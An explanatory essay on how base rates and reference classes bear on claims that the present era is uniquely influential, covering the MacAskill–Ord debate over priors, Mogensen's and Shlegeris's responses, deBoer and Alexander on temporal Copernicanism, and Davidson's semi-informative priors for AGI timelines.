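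A wish to matter may lead people towards the truth. Li Si's ambition led him to Qin, which went on to unite China. Ambitious scientists also try to enter fields where big discoveries seem close. If they choose well, those with the strongest wish to matter will often work on things that matter. Pointing out their motive would then do less to discredit their belief that they live at a turning point.

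MacAskill has a broader argument that does not need any particular motive. If someone deals you a pack of cards in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, he thinks that if you seem to be among the most influential people who will ever live, you should suspect a mistake in your reasoning. In an invented example, you have a 10% chance of being a poor reasoner on this subject, and poor reasoners reach that conclusion 20% of the time. Good reasoners reach it only when it is true, in 1 case in 10,000. The comparison is then:

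0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for poor reasoning

0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 for good reasoning

A mistake would be about 220 times more likely than a correct conclusion. But if good reasoners reached the conclusion in 1 case in 20, the second figure would be 0.045, and the chance of a mistake would be about 31%. MacAskill's suspicion therefore depends mostly on how rare it is for anyone to be in such a position.

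## How improbable a decisive era is before any evidence

Before looking at evidence about the present, MacAskill puts the chance that people today are among the most influential who will ever live as low as one in a million trillion. Toby Ord gives a similar-sounding claim a chance of about 1 in 20. The two philosophers know much the same facts, so the gap must come from how they choose a prior and exactly which claims they assign probabilities to.

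### Give now or invest for later

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Expected good is the average good across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He chose this definition to help altruists decide whether to give now or invest so that someone can give more later.

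The case for investing rests on compound growth. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point higher than the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy rises sevenfold over the same period. Someone who cares equally about people in all periods and thinks civilisation may last millions of years loses very little by waiting two centuries. One reply is that the present offers chances to do good that will not come again, which would make it an unusually influential time.

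Influentialness differs from importance. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics was very influential, even if they said nothing to him. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* also notes that the 20th century may have been more important than the 17th, but one altruist might have achieved more in the 17th because a fifth as many people were alive.

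A "unit of resources" has no obvious definition over such long periods. The 2019 post suggests a megajoule of stored energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

MacAskill also prefers to compare people rather than times, since a farmer in the Central African Republic can't use most of the opportunities open to a rich philanthropist. He therefore tests the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He suggests defining "among the most influential" as the top million.

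### The prior from random sampling

The self-sampling assumption is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random observer from your reference class. If n people ever live and m of them have some property, your prior probability of having it is m/n. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing else should put the chance of being among the country's 100 funniest at 1 in 54,000.

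To apply the rule to influence, MacAskill needs the number of people still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. A billion people in each century would make 10,000 trillion people. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and if our descendants settled a thousandth of them with that many people each, the total would be a trillion trillion. The prior for being in the top million is then:

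10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a million trillion

If the future population is much larger than a hundred trillion, the prior can be roughly the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is 10⁶ / 10¹⁴, or one in a hundred million, which is closer to the chance of winning a lottery. MacAskill's argument does not depend on which figure is right, because both are tiny.

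One objection is that people can affect the future but not the past, so earlier people should have more influence. MacAskill agrees but thinks this hardly matters, since the first person who ever lived had only twice as many lives ahead of her as the person in the middle. But one person may not be able to reach everyone who comes later. Someone born on one of a hundred million settled planets, for example, might have great difficulty affecting the others. MacAskill accepts that this makes early people more influential, but he treats it as evidence to consider after choosing the prior.

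### Ord's prior for events that can happen only once

Ord replied to the 2019 post that MacAskill's argument depended mostly on its choice of prior, and that the uniform prior was the wrong one. He had in mind events that can happen only once, such as extinction or value lock-in. If such an event has the same known chance p in every century until it happens, the chance that it happens in century k is p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. This falls as k rises, because an early occurrence prevents a later one.

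Nobody knows p. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this kind of problem by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. Each century without the event makes high values less plausible. After n such centuries, each value of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that the event happens in the next century is the weighted average of p:

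∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule, the chance is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third, if nothing has happened before then. Ord thinks values of p near 0 or 1 are more likely than those in between. He therefore prefers a prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives such values more weight and makes the chance 1/(2n + 2).

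*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no decisive event has happened yet, the chance that one happens this century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 by Jeffreys' prior.

Ord thinks counting lives is better than counting centuries, which makes sense if people cause these events. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Measured in lives, the next century is about a twentieth as long as all of history so far, which raises the chances to about 1 in 20 and 1 in 40. Another reader of the post counted years of life, which gives modern people more weight because they live longer, and got roughly 1 in 7 and 1 in 14. With priors like these, ordinary evidence could easily raise the probability above 10%.

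### MacAskill's objections and Ord's answers

MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Suppose the first human wonders whether she is the strongest person who will ever live. She should put the probability at 50% under the rule, even if she knows that billions of people will follow her.

The probabilities also fail to add up. If exactly three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential. But the rule gives their chances a total of:

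1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

Ord answered that he would not use the rule for a superlative like "strongest" when the total population is known. He would use it only if the population were radically uncertain, or if one occurrence ruled out later ones. This accounts for the missing quarter, which is the chance that three centuries pass without a lock-in. There is no equivalent chance with three people, because one of them must be the strongest.

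MacAskill's complaint about start dates is harder to answer. He asked why the count should begin with *Homo sapiens* rather than the industrial revolution or the first mammals. The table applies both formulas to rough dates.

| Start of the count | Centuries so far | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 3 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 8 |
| Civilisation | 50 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 102 |
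| *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 4,002 |
| The genus *Homo* | 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Mammals | 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 million |

Ord accepted that a vague starting point is a problem, but said it matters less if one counts lives, because human populations were so small for so long. This helps with very early start dates, but starting the count in 1760 would still give a much higher prior. MacAskill's prior also depends on an end date, and his two figures for the future population give priors that differ by a factor of ten billion.

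He also worried that Laplace's rule could be applied to too many hypotheses, such as a lock-in of Kantian values, a lock-in of fascist values, and a lock-in of any values at all. All three would get the same probability, although the third must be at least as likely as the first two together. Ord agreed that one has to start with a separate judgement about each event, such as how long one would expect to wait for a 50% chance of it. The rule is then used only to revise that judgement as centuries pass without the event. This is a large concession, because the initial judgement can greatly change the answer.

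Perhaps the most damaging objection is that Ord's prior makes the past very surprising. By Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through n centuries without the event is 1/(n + 1), which is 1 in 2,001 for the whole of human history. Ord thought this reflected poorly on the prior without quite ruling it out. (Jeffreys' prior does better, at about 1 in 80.)

The quiet past also affects another of Ord's arguments, that anyone who gives his prior even moderate weight will end up with a substantial probability. Suppose you give equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a theory on which the event has a one-in-a-million chance each century. Because 2,000 quiet centuries are very unlikely under the rule and almost certain under the theory, your weight on the rule falls to about 1 in 2,000, and the event's chance this century is about 1 in 800,000. Ord admitted that mixing priors would lessen or eliminate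 the effect he had described. If you count in steps of 5 billion lives, though, history is only about 20 steps long, so the rule keeps a weight of 1 in 22 and the chance is about 0.2%.

### Mogensen's correction

The 2019 post contained a mistake about averages. MacAskill assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. That makes the expected number of centuries at least a million, so he gave this century a prior of 1 in a million. William Kiely, a reader, showed that if each of the 10 billion possible centuries had a chance of 1 in a million, the chances would add up to 10,000, and they can't exceed 1.

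In March 2020 MacAskill amended the post to say that the prior is 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries. That is correct, but it leaves open what to do when nobody knows n. Mogensen gives the answer. If N is the uncertain number of people still to come, in millions and including those alive now, the prior for being in the top million is

Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

where E means the expected value. It is not 1/E(N), and the two can be very far apart. In an invented example, someone tosses a coin and gives a prize to one person chosen at random, out of 10 people if the coin lands heads and out of a million if it lands tails. You are in the group. Your chance of winning is half of 1/10 plus half of one in a million, or about 5%. Dividing 1 by the average size of the group would give 1 in 500,000.

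Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. In that case N is 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes

0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000

to the prior. Whatever happens in the other 90% can only add to it. The result is at least 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. For centuries the effect is even larger. If there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential of those remaining, because it may have no competitors.

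None of this shows an error in the arithmetic of MacAskill's published chapter, which gives the prior probability of being among the million most influential people, assuming a vast future. Mogensen objects that this condition assumes survival, which Parfit did not, and suggests assuming instead that the expected future population is astronomical. Someone who fears extinction can accept that assumption, but it does not imply the tiny prior.

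In his discussion with Kiely, MacAskill accepted the point about averages but defended his focus on large futures, arguing that only those matter much to an altruist who cares about the long run. Kiely replied that people might have to get past some danger to have a large future. Those who failed would have had a small future that they could have made large. Kiely's reply seems right, because a doctor estimating how much good a treatment can do has to count the patients who would die without it.

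MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, a rule that gives a hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of people who would exist if it were true. With that extra weight, the prior is exactly 1/E(N) after all. But this holds only for someone who does not yet know when they live. In a future with a trillion trillion people, only a tiny fraction of people belong to the present generation, so learning that you belong to it cancels the extra weight. The chance that ours is the last generation returns to 10%, and the prior is again at least 1 in 77,000.

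At least 100 billion people have already lived, so under the self-sampling assumption, the chance of being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen thinks this low prior does little to support MacAskill's argument, because nobody can send money to the dead and MacAskill himself believes the present is more influential than any earlier time.

### Shlegeris on being early

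The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that most of the surprise in MacAskill's claim comes from being early in history, not from being influential. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. Yet MacAskill accepts that we may be that early. If about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive today, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as living this early.

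Someone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are unusually influential should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are unusually early. Shlegeris thinks this would lead them to conclude that the future is short or that we are in a simulation of an early period, not that early people lack influence. Early people have fairly ordinary reasons to be influential, since there are few of them and they all live on one planet. Parfit thought that being confined to one planet made the present dangerous.

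One can see his point in a calculation that another reader made, taking the 10 billion most influential people of all time and the first 100 billion people to live. Let q be the chance that a person from the first group is also in the second. The chance that an early person is among the most influential is then:

q × 10 billion / 100 billion = q/10

The answer no longer depends on the total number of people who will ever live, so a large future doesn't make it tiny. If q is 10%, an early person has a 1% chance of being in the influential group. For MacAskill's top million, one would divide q by 100,000 instead of 10, because a million people would be a very small share of early people even if they all lived early.

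Nobody has a good way to estimate q. The direction of causation and the possibility of an early lock-in suggest a high value, while the growth of knowledge suggests a low one. MacAskill found this framing helpful and agreed that living early should enormously raise the probability that one's era is decisive, though by less than Ord's prior implies.

Shlegeris also noticed that the argument counts against investing. If money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, people who live early and invest can do far more good than almost anyone born later. That would also make us exceptionally influential, which is just as unlikely under the self-sampling assumption. An altruist who uses the argument to reject the idea of a decisive era therefore can't rely on the exceptional influence of early investors.

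### Whether influence will keep rising

MacAskill has a second argument that does not depend on any prior. If influentialness has risen with knowledge, as he believes, and people keep learning, later people will probably be able to do more good with the same resources than we can.

MacAskill's main comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw could produce mice. This person did not know that an asteroid could end human history and could not have stopped one. MacAskill puts even more weight on their moral beliefs, since most Europeans of the time accepted slavery and the torture of heretics. He thinks that if this person had wanted to help humanity in the long run, they should have passed their money on to us.

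MacAskill admits that the case is weaker for more recent dates, but he thinks it still holds. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, so an altruist in 1970 did not know about one of the main ways nuclear war might threaten civilisation. Our descendants still have plenty to discover. MacAskill says we don't yet know how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit.

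The argument depends partly on what one thinks morality is. A Victorian who believed in moral truth might have hoped that later generations would get closer to it. The 2019 post acknowledges that a Victorian who only wanted Victorian values to prevail would have been foolish to leave money to people with different values.

Mogensen doubts that MacAskill has established the trend. MacAskill compares 1600, 1920 and 1970 with today, but says little about whether people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1400. His examples might show only that the present is unusual, which the self-sampling assumption should make him reluctant to believe.

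The claim that later people have more influence is also odd, because everything they do depends on what earlier people did. Mogensen thinks it can be true only because of how MacAskill separates spending from investing. If someone in 1600 did good by shaping what later people could do, MacAskill can call that investment and leave it out of that person's influence.

But the line between direct spending and investment is unclear. MacAskill counts working to increase the number of altruists as investment. Yet he seems to count shaping lasting religious values as direct spending, since he mentions it as a possible exception to his view that people in 1600 had few good opportunities. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, nearly everything a longtermist does would be investment, and there would be almost no choice between the two.

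Another difficulty is whose beliefs to use when calculating "expected good". MacAskill uses ours. But by our probabilities, a person in 1600 could have done a great deal of good, and ignorance only made them unlikely to find the right action. Mogensen suggests fixing this by using the person's beliefs to work out what they would have chosen if they had tried to do as much good as possible, and then using our beliefs to judge the result.

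The most serious problem, which that repair doesn't fix, is that an altruist needs to know whether spending beats investing today, and MacAskill traces only the value of spending through history. Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 2 in 1800 and 4 in 2000, and that a unit invested in those years did the same. Influentialness would have doubled every 200 years, but nobody would ever have had a reason to prefer investing. As Mogensen says, anyone who took the rising trend as a reason to save would be misled.

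Shlegeris thought influence had probably been rising, and expected the year someone builds the first superintelligence to be more influential than the year he was writing. But he did not think the rise could last long if it came from growing danger. At a 10% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If there is a vast future, the risk must eventually fall, and the peak could well come this century even if this is not the most important decade.

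### Different claims and real disagreements

Much of the gap between the published numbers exists because they are answers to different questions.

| Claim | Prior | From |
|---|---|---|
| A given person is in the top million, if a trillion trillion people are to come | 1 in a million trillion | MacAskill |
| The same, if a hundred trillion are to come | 1 in 100 million | MacAskill |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the present generation is the last | At least 1 in 77,000 | Mogensen |
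| A one-time decisive event happens this century, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 or 4,000 | Ord |
| The same, counting lives | 1 in 20 or 40 | Ord |

Ord's figures are probabilities for an event, while MacAskill's are for a person. Even if a decisive event were certain to happen this century, most people alive would not be among the million with the most influence over it. Multiplying Ord's 1 in 20 by the chance of being in that million, out of 7.7 billion people, gives about 1 in 154,000 for a given person, which is not far from Mogensen's figure. There may also be decisive events that nobody can affect, in which case MacAskill would not call the time influential.

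Converting the figures still leaves a gap between 1 in 154,000 and one in a million trillion. Most of this gap comes from how much information each prior includes. MacAskill's is for someone who does not know when in history they live, while Ord's already includes the fact that only 2,000 centuries have passed. It should not matter whether this fact is part of the prior or added later as evidence. When MacAskill adds it, along with other unusual features of the present such as fast economic growth, he puts the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he calls the range made-up and unstable. This range is much closer to Ord's 2.5% or 5% than the figure in the first row of the table.

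MacAskill, Ord and Shlegeris give different answers to the same question, which is how much living early in history should raise the probability that one's own era is decisive. MacAskill and Mogensen likewise disagree about whether past growth in knowledge is a reason to invest now.

That decision may not require comparing the present with all of future history. Greg Lewis, another reader of the 2019 post, pointed out that an altruist only has to compare the present with times their money can reach, perhaps the next 1,000 years. If each of the next ten centuries is equally likely, before any evidence, to be the most influential, this one has a 1 in 10 chance. MacAskill replies that even a small chance of passing money on for longer could be worth a great deal. He also thinks it unlikely that people alive today can do more good than anyone else who will live in the next 1,000 years. Still,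 ordinary evidence can overcome a prior of 1 in 10.

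## Which past cases to count when setting the base rate

A prior based on past cases depends on which cases one counts. In the 19th century the British logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people who moved to Madeira became less healthy, but that nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefited. A doctor advising John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, would reach opposite conclusions about sending him to Madeira depending on which group the doctor used.

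The reference class problem is that any event belongs to many classes, and each class may give it a different probability. Smith's doctor could look for records of other English people with tuberculosis, but some events have no such close matches. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could still have treated a Greek exit as a possible failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

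### A lifetime in 300,000 years

deBoer used the whole of human existence as his reference class. He supposed that our species is 250,000 years old and will last another 50,000, and he gave Yuval Noah Harari a lifespan of 100 years. He wrote that this was about 0.33% of the total, but 100 divided by 300,000 is 0.033%, so his slip made his own case look ten times weaker.

deBoer took this percentage as the chance that Harari's life overlaps with the most important period in history, or even with "a particularly important period". It is really the chance that a lifetime includes one particular moment. If a decisive period lasts 200 years, anyone born during it or in the century before will see some of it, which raises the chance to 300/300,000, or 0.1%. With 30 such periods, well spaced, it would be 3%. One of deBoer's readers could not name an uneventful century in all of recorded history,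 and on that view everyone lives in an important period.

A more serious problem is that deBoer treats every year as equally likely to be decisive. The essayist Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, agrees that this is right for asteroid strikes but points out that new weapons were far more likely to appear in the 20th century than between 184,500 and 184,400 BC. Alexander was one of the people deBoer had accused of exaggerating the importance of their own time.

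Alexander also notes that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, during deBoer's lifetime, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. One near miss is a small sample, but accidental nuclear war was impossible before 1945, and that is enough to show that counting years is the wrong way to set a base rate for this kind of danger.

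### Counting people and economic growth

Some events are more likely when more people are alive. The greatest playwright in history, for example, is more likely to live in a century with a large population. About 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, a figure deBoer himself cites as evidence that the present is less crowded than people think.

For inventions, Alexander prefers to count technical and economic progress. World output rose from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion during deBoer's life, so two-thirds of all growth in annual output happened in that time. Alexander thinks proportional growth is a better measure, because a tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 matters less than farming did when it raised one from 10 to 100. By that measure, he estimates that about 20% of all progress happened in deBoer's lifetime.

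deBoer had argued that progress slowed sharply after about 1970. Alexander therefore repeated the exercise with total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and got roughly 15%. He settled on 15% as the chance that the greatest technological advance so far happened in deBoer's lifetime.

Alexander then estimated the chance of a singularity, which the economist Robin Hanson defines as a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubled his 15% to get a chance of about 30% that one happens in a given lifetime.

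Doubling the 15% is nearly right (the chance of at least one of the two revolutions is 1 − 0.85², or 28%). But 15% was the chance that a past event fell within deBoer's lifetime, and we already know that neither revolution did. It works as a forecast only if the next lifetime contains as much progress as deBoer's did and revolutions keep arriving at the same rate per unit of progress. Both assumptions are reasonable, but Alexander does not defend them.

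DeBoer's 20% for economic growth also depends on a starting date that he does not give. Output tripled in his lifetime. If that was a fifth of all progress, output has tripled only five times, starting from about $0.5 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy in 1500. Farming was thousands of years old by then, so the count should include only the later of the two revolutions. The table uses earlier starting dates, assuming that people lived on $1,000 a year and that the population was 5 million when farming began and 100,000 when our species began.

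| Start of the count | Triplings since then | Share in deBoer's lifetime | Revolutions since then | Chance per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 5.0 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Beginning of farming | 9.2 | 11% | 2 | About 22% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 12.7 | 8% | 2 | About 16% |

Alexander's 30% therefore looks somewhat high, though he warned that such details could change his results by a factor of two or three. Two events are also very few to estimate a rate from. If revolutions arrive at random, a standard 95% confidence interval around his 30% runs from 4% to 66%. Even 4% is about 100 times deBoer's figure.

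Alexander is less sure about the end of the world. He says that if it ended tomorrow, 7% of all humans who have ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetimes, so living at the end would not be an absurd coincidence. That is a good reply to deBoer, but it does not give the chance that the world will end. Even if that chance were one in a billion, 7% of humans would still be alive to see the end if it happened. Alexander recognises this and says he does not know how to get from one number to the other, although he tentatively suggests 7% for both.

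### Whether any time can be typical

deBoer named his principle after the Copernican principle in astronomy, which holds that we do not occupy a special place in the universe. Two astronomers doubt that it can be extended to time. Milan Ćirković and Amedeo Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, explain that the universe looks much the same everywhere on a large enough scale, so one can average over a huge volume and ask whether our region is close to the average. The universe does not stay the same over time, and nobody can average over a future they do not know. They compare someone who calls the present typical with someone who stops watching a football match at half-time because the score is "typical enough".

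Star formation is one example. Galaxies will eventually run out of gas to make stars, so over an endless future the average rate of star formation is zero. Anyone who can see new stars forming is therefore living at an atypical time.

Ćirković and Balbi stress that their argument does not support chronocentrism, citing Fowles's definition of the term. If nobody can say what a typical time is, nobody can use that to claim that ours is special. They would allow comparisons within a limited period if one knew how the relevant conditions changed during it.

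Their objection is strongest against claims about all of history, past and future. deBoer made up the 50,000 years he added for the future, and a different guess would have changed his answer. Someone asking only whether this is the most important time so far does not need to know the future, but still has to decide whether to count years, people or progress.

### What a false alarm is worth

Many people prefer to count predictions. Max TK, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes a tendency to dismiss people who worry about AI as "doomsday prophets", on the grounds that such prophets have always been wrong.

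Alexander is baffled by a version of this argument in which people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. He replies that one can just as easily list dangers people underestimated, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Coffee is also a poor example, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them. He admits that his own side does something similar when it cites Rutherford's "moonshine" remark as a reason to take superintelligent AI seriously.

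The value of an example depends on how someone found it. Suppose you know that warnings of a certain kind come true either 10% or 50% of the time, but not which. If you pick a warning at random and it turns out to be false, the Bayes factor in favour of the lower rate is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If you pick ten at random and all turn out to be false, the factor is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. But if someone went looking for a false alarm, they would have found one at either rate, so the factor is 1.

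The strongest version of the argument therefore starts with a fair sample of past cases and treats it as evidence about the people who raise alarms. If they raise alarms just as readily when there is no danger, a new alarm is almost no evidence of danger. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, compares such claims to those of start-up founders. Many founders think their company will be the next Google, and nearly all of them are wrong, so an investor should ask what makes a particular company different. He accepts that most people who have called their own cause hugely important must also have been wrong.

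It is hard to agree on which past cases to count. According to a review Karnofsky cites, excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and after that few experts expected human-level AI in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software. One could count this history as a single false alarm about human-level AI, or as dozens if each optimistic researcher is counted separately.

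Some supposed false alarms also turn out to have been justified. In 2013 researchers working for the European Environment Agency examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment, and confirmed that only four were false. They did not count unresolved cases or alarms that had never led to regulation, so a broader definition would have produced more false alarms.

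### Predictions that nobody could record as correct

Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be here to count it. This is a form of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived long enough to be seen.

Suppose there are 2,000 inhabited planets. On half of them, each warning of extinction has a 20% chance of being right, and on the other half every warning is false. After ten warnings, people will survive on all 1,000 safe planets and on about 107 of the dangerous ones (1,000 × 0.8¹⁰). Historians on all these planets will have counted ten false alarms out of ten, but on the dangerous planets the eleventh warning still has a 20% chance of being right.

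Past false alarms are still evidence about the next warning. Most survivors live on safe planets, so someone who doesn't know which kind they live on can lower their estimate that theirs is dangerous from 50% to about 10%. The chance that the next warning is right then falls from 10% to about 2%. This inference holds only if the old and new warnings concern similar dangers. The Millerites' survival in 1844 is evidence against Miller's reading of the Book of Daniel, but it is very weak evidence about the dangers of machines.

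Smaller disasters leave survivors to write about them. The Black Death and the Second World War killed tens of millions of people each, so a list of predicted disasters on that scale can include correct predictions. Scientists have also observed thousands of minor asteroid impacts, which they can use to estimate how much rarer large ones are. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a comparable model for AI.

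### Dangerous inventions and general-purpose technologies

Another option is to count inventions instead of predictions. *AI Reference Classes* (Zachary Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses inventions as one of many classes, which also include species that died out after humans arrived and cars that manufacturers recalled. For inventions that once seemed threatening, the estimated chance of causing human extinction ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%.

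No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimated chance that the next one will depends only on the prior and the number of past inventions counted. With Jeffreys' prior, the chance is 0.6% if the list has 81 inventions and 6.25% if it has seven. Counting all explosives as one invention therefore gives a higher estimate from the same history than counting gunpowder, dynamite and TNT separately.

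Inventions that people expected to be revolutionary make a more useful reference class, because some of them were revolutionary. Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that a major invention transforms the world at about 1% to 18%, depending on which inventions count as major and what counts as transforming the world.

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy and makes other inventions possible, as steam power and electricity did. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Seven date from the 20th century, including the computer and the internet. If AI is another, its arrival would be fairly ordinary by recent standards.

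Very few of the 24 general-purpose technologies changed the world as much as farming or industry did. There have been only two changes on that scale, and counting one technology for each gives two out of 24, or 8%. But the domestication of animals also helped to bring about the first change, and the factory system the second, and both are listed separately. Counting every technology that played a central part gives four out of 24, or 17%. So even someone who is sure that AI is a general-purpose technology could reasonably start with an 8% to 17% chance that it will bring about another industrial revolution.

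### Ambitious research goals

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used attempts to reach a difficult goal, a class closer to what AI researchers are doing. He wanted to estimate when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into the research and whether it had produced AGI.

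There had been 64 years of failure by 2020. Laplace's rule would then give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036. But the rule would also have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year, which Davidson thought far too high. He replaced it with a lower starting chance of 1/N, based on past cases. In his simplest version, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is:

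m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Technologies that a scientific field is seriously trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) or 1 in 50 (optimistic) |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were working on in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
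| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considered the first class the most informative. He found 11 such technologies, which took a median of 75 years to achieve. All of them succeeded, so the list leaves out failures such as the alchemists' attempts to turn lead into gold. He chose his cautious figure partly to allow for these omissions.

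A comment on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same method should work for other ambitious goals, such as mind reading. Davidson's second reference class is a check of this kind. If the method implied that researchers would soon achieve most of the ambitious goals they were working on in 2020, its starting probability would be too high.

He also tried counting researchers' work and computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made, which raised his estimates. After combining the different versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. More cautious and more aggressive assumptions gave 1% to 18% for 2036, and 5% to 35% for 2100.

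Much less happened in an ancient year than in a modern one, so Davidson gives ancient years less weight. Counting every year equally from 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut the simple estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. When Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate was about 3%. Ord corrects for the same difference by counting lives.

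A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's work, calls his method "useless" because there was never a clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability. Davidson replies that the trials don't have to be real, since other ways of spreading the probability over time give similar results if the inputs are similar. His reply is fair on the mathematics, but the starting probability is still a judgement, and he agrees that it matters more than anything else in the calculation.

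The imaginary observer also knows nothing about what AI systems can do. If AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, however much the systems had improved. Davidson meant his figures only as a starting point for people who look at such evidence.

His 20% by 2100 is close to the 16% to 22% per lifetime in the corrected version of Alexander's sum. This agreement gives only limited support to either figure, because both calculations use the farming and industrial revolutions and the two men were estimating different things. AGI might not cause another industrial revolution, and another technology could cause one first. Davidson's limit of 1 in 130 a year for transformative technologies would allow a chance of up to 46% over 80 years.

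### How to choose a class

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no reference class fits extinction from AI, and that governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability. They reject comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, because none of these shows whether people could build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters' track records help little with such rare events. By their calculation, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% is overstating rare risks.

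This is a strong argument against trusting any single number, but a government that ignores a risk is also guessing how large it is. Andrew Lohn (2026) suggests in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that policymakers can describe uncertainty in other ways when there is too little evidence to estimate a probability. People who still want a base rate can avoid the worst mistakes by following three rules.

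Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecast based on past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced those cases and the process behind the event being forecast. Asteroid impacts don't depend on human activity, so the right base rate is impacts per year. Inventions come from research, so it is better to measure their rate against research effort or technical progress. A list of failed prophecies is most useful for judging claims that rest on someone's word.

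It is safer to write down the starting date and what counts as a case before calculating the base rate, because anyone who chooses the class afterwards can get almost any result they like. Freitas-Groff's estimates for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class. Davidson suggests collecting technological predictions from 1850 to 1920 that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, then checking how many came true. The researcher would have to include forgotten predictions too.

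**Report several classes.** The results differ partly because the classes answer different questions, as the table shows.

| What one counts | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Years | One decisive moment falls in a given lifetime | 0.033% |
| Economic growth | Another industrial revolution in a lifetime | 16–22% |
| Threatening inventions | The next one causes human extinction | 0.6–6% |
| General-purpose technologies | The next one brings another industrial revolution | 8–17% |
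| Ambitious research goals | AGI by 2100 | 5–35% |

Failed predictions of extinction have no row because their success rate would be zero however dangerous the world was.

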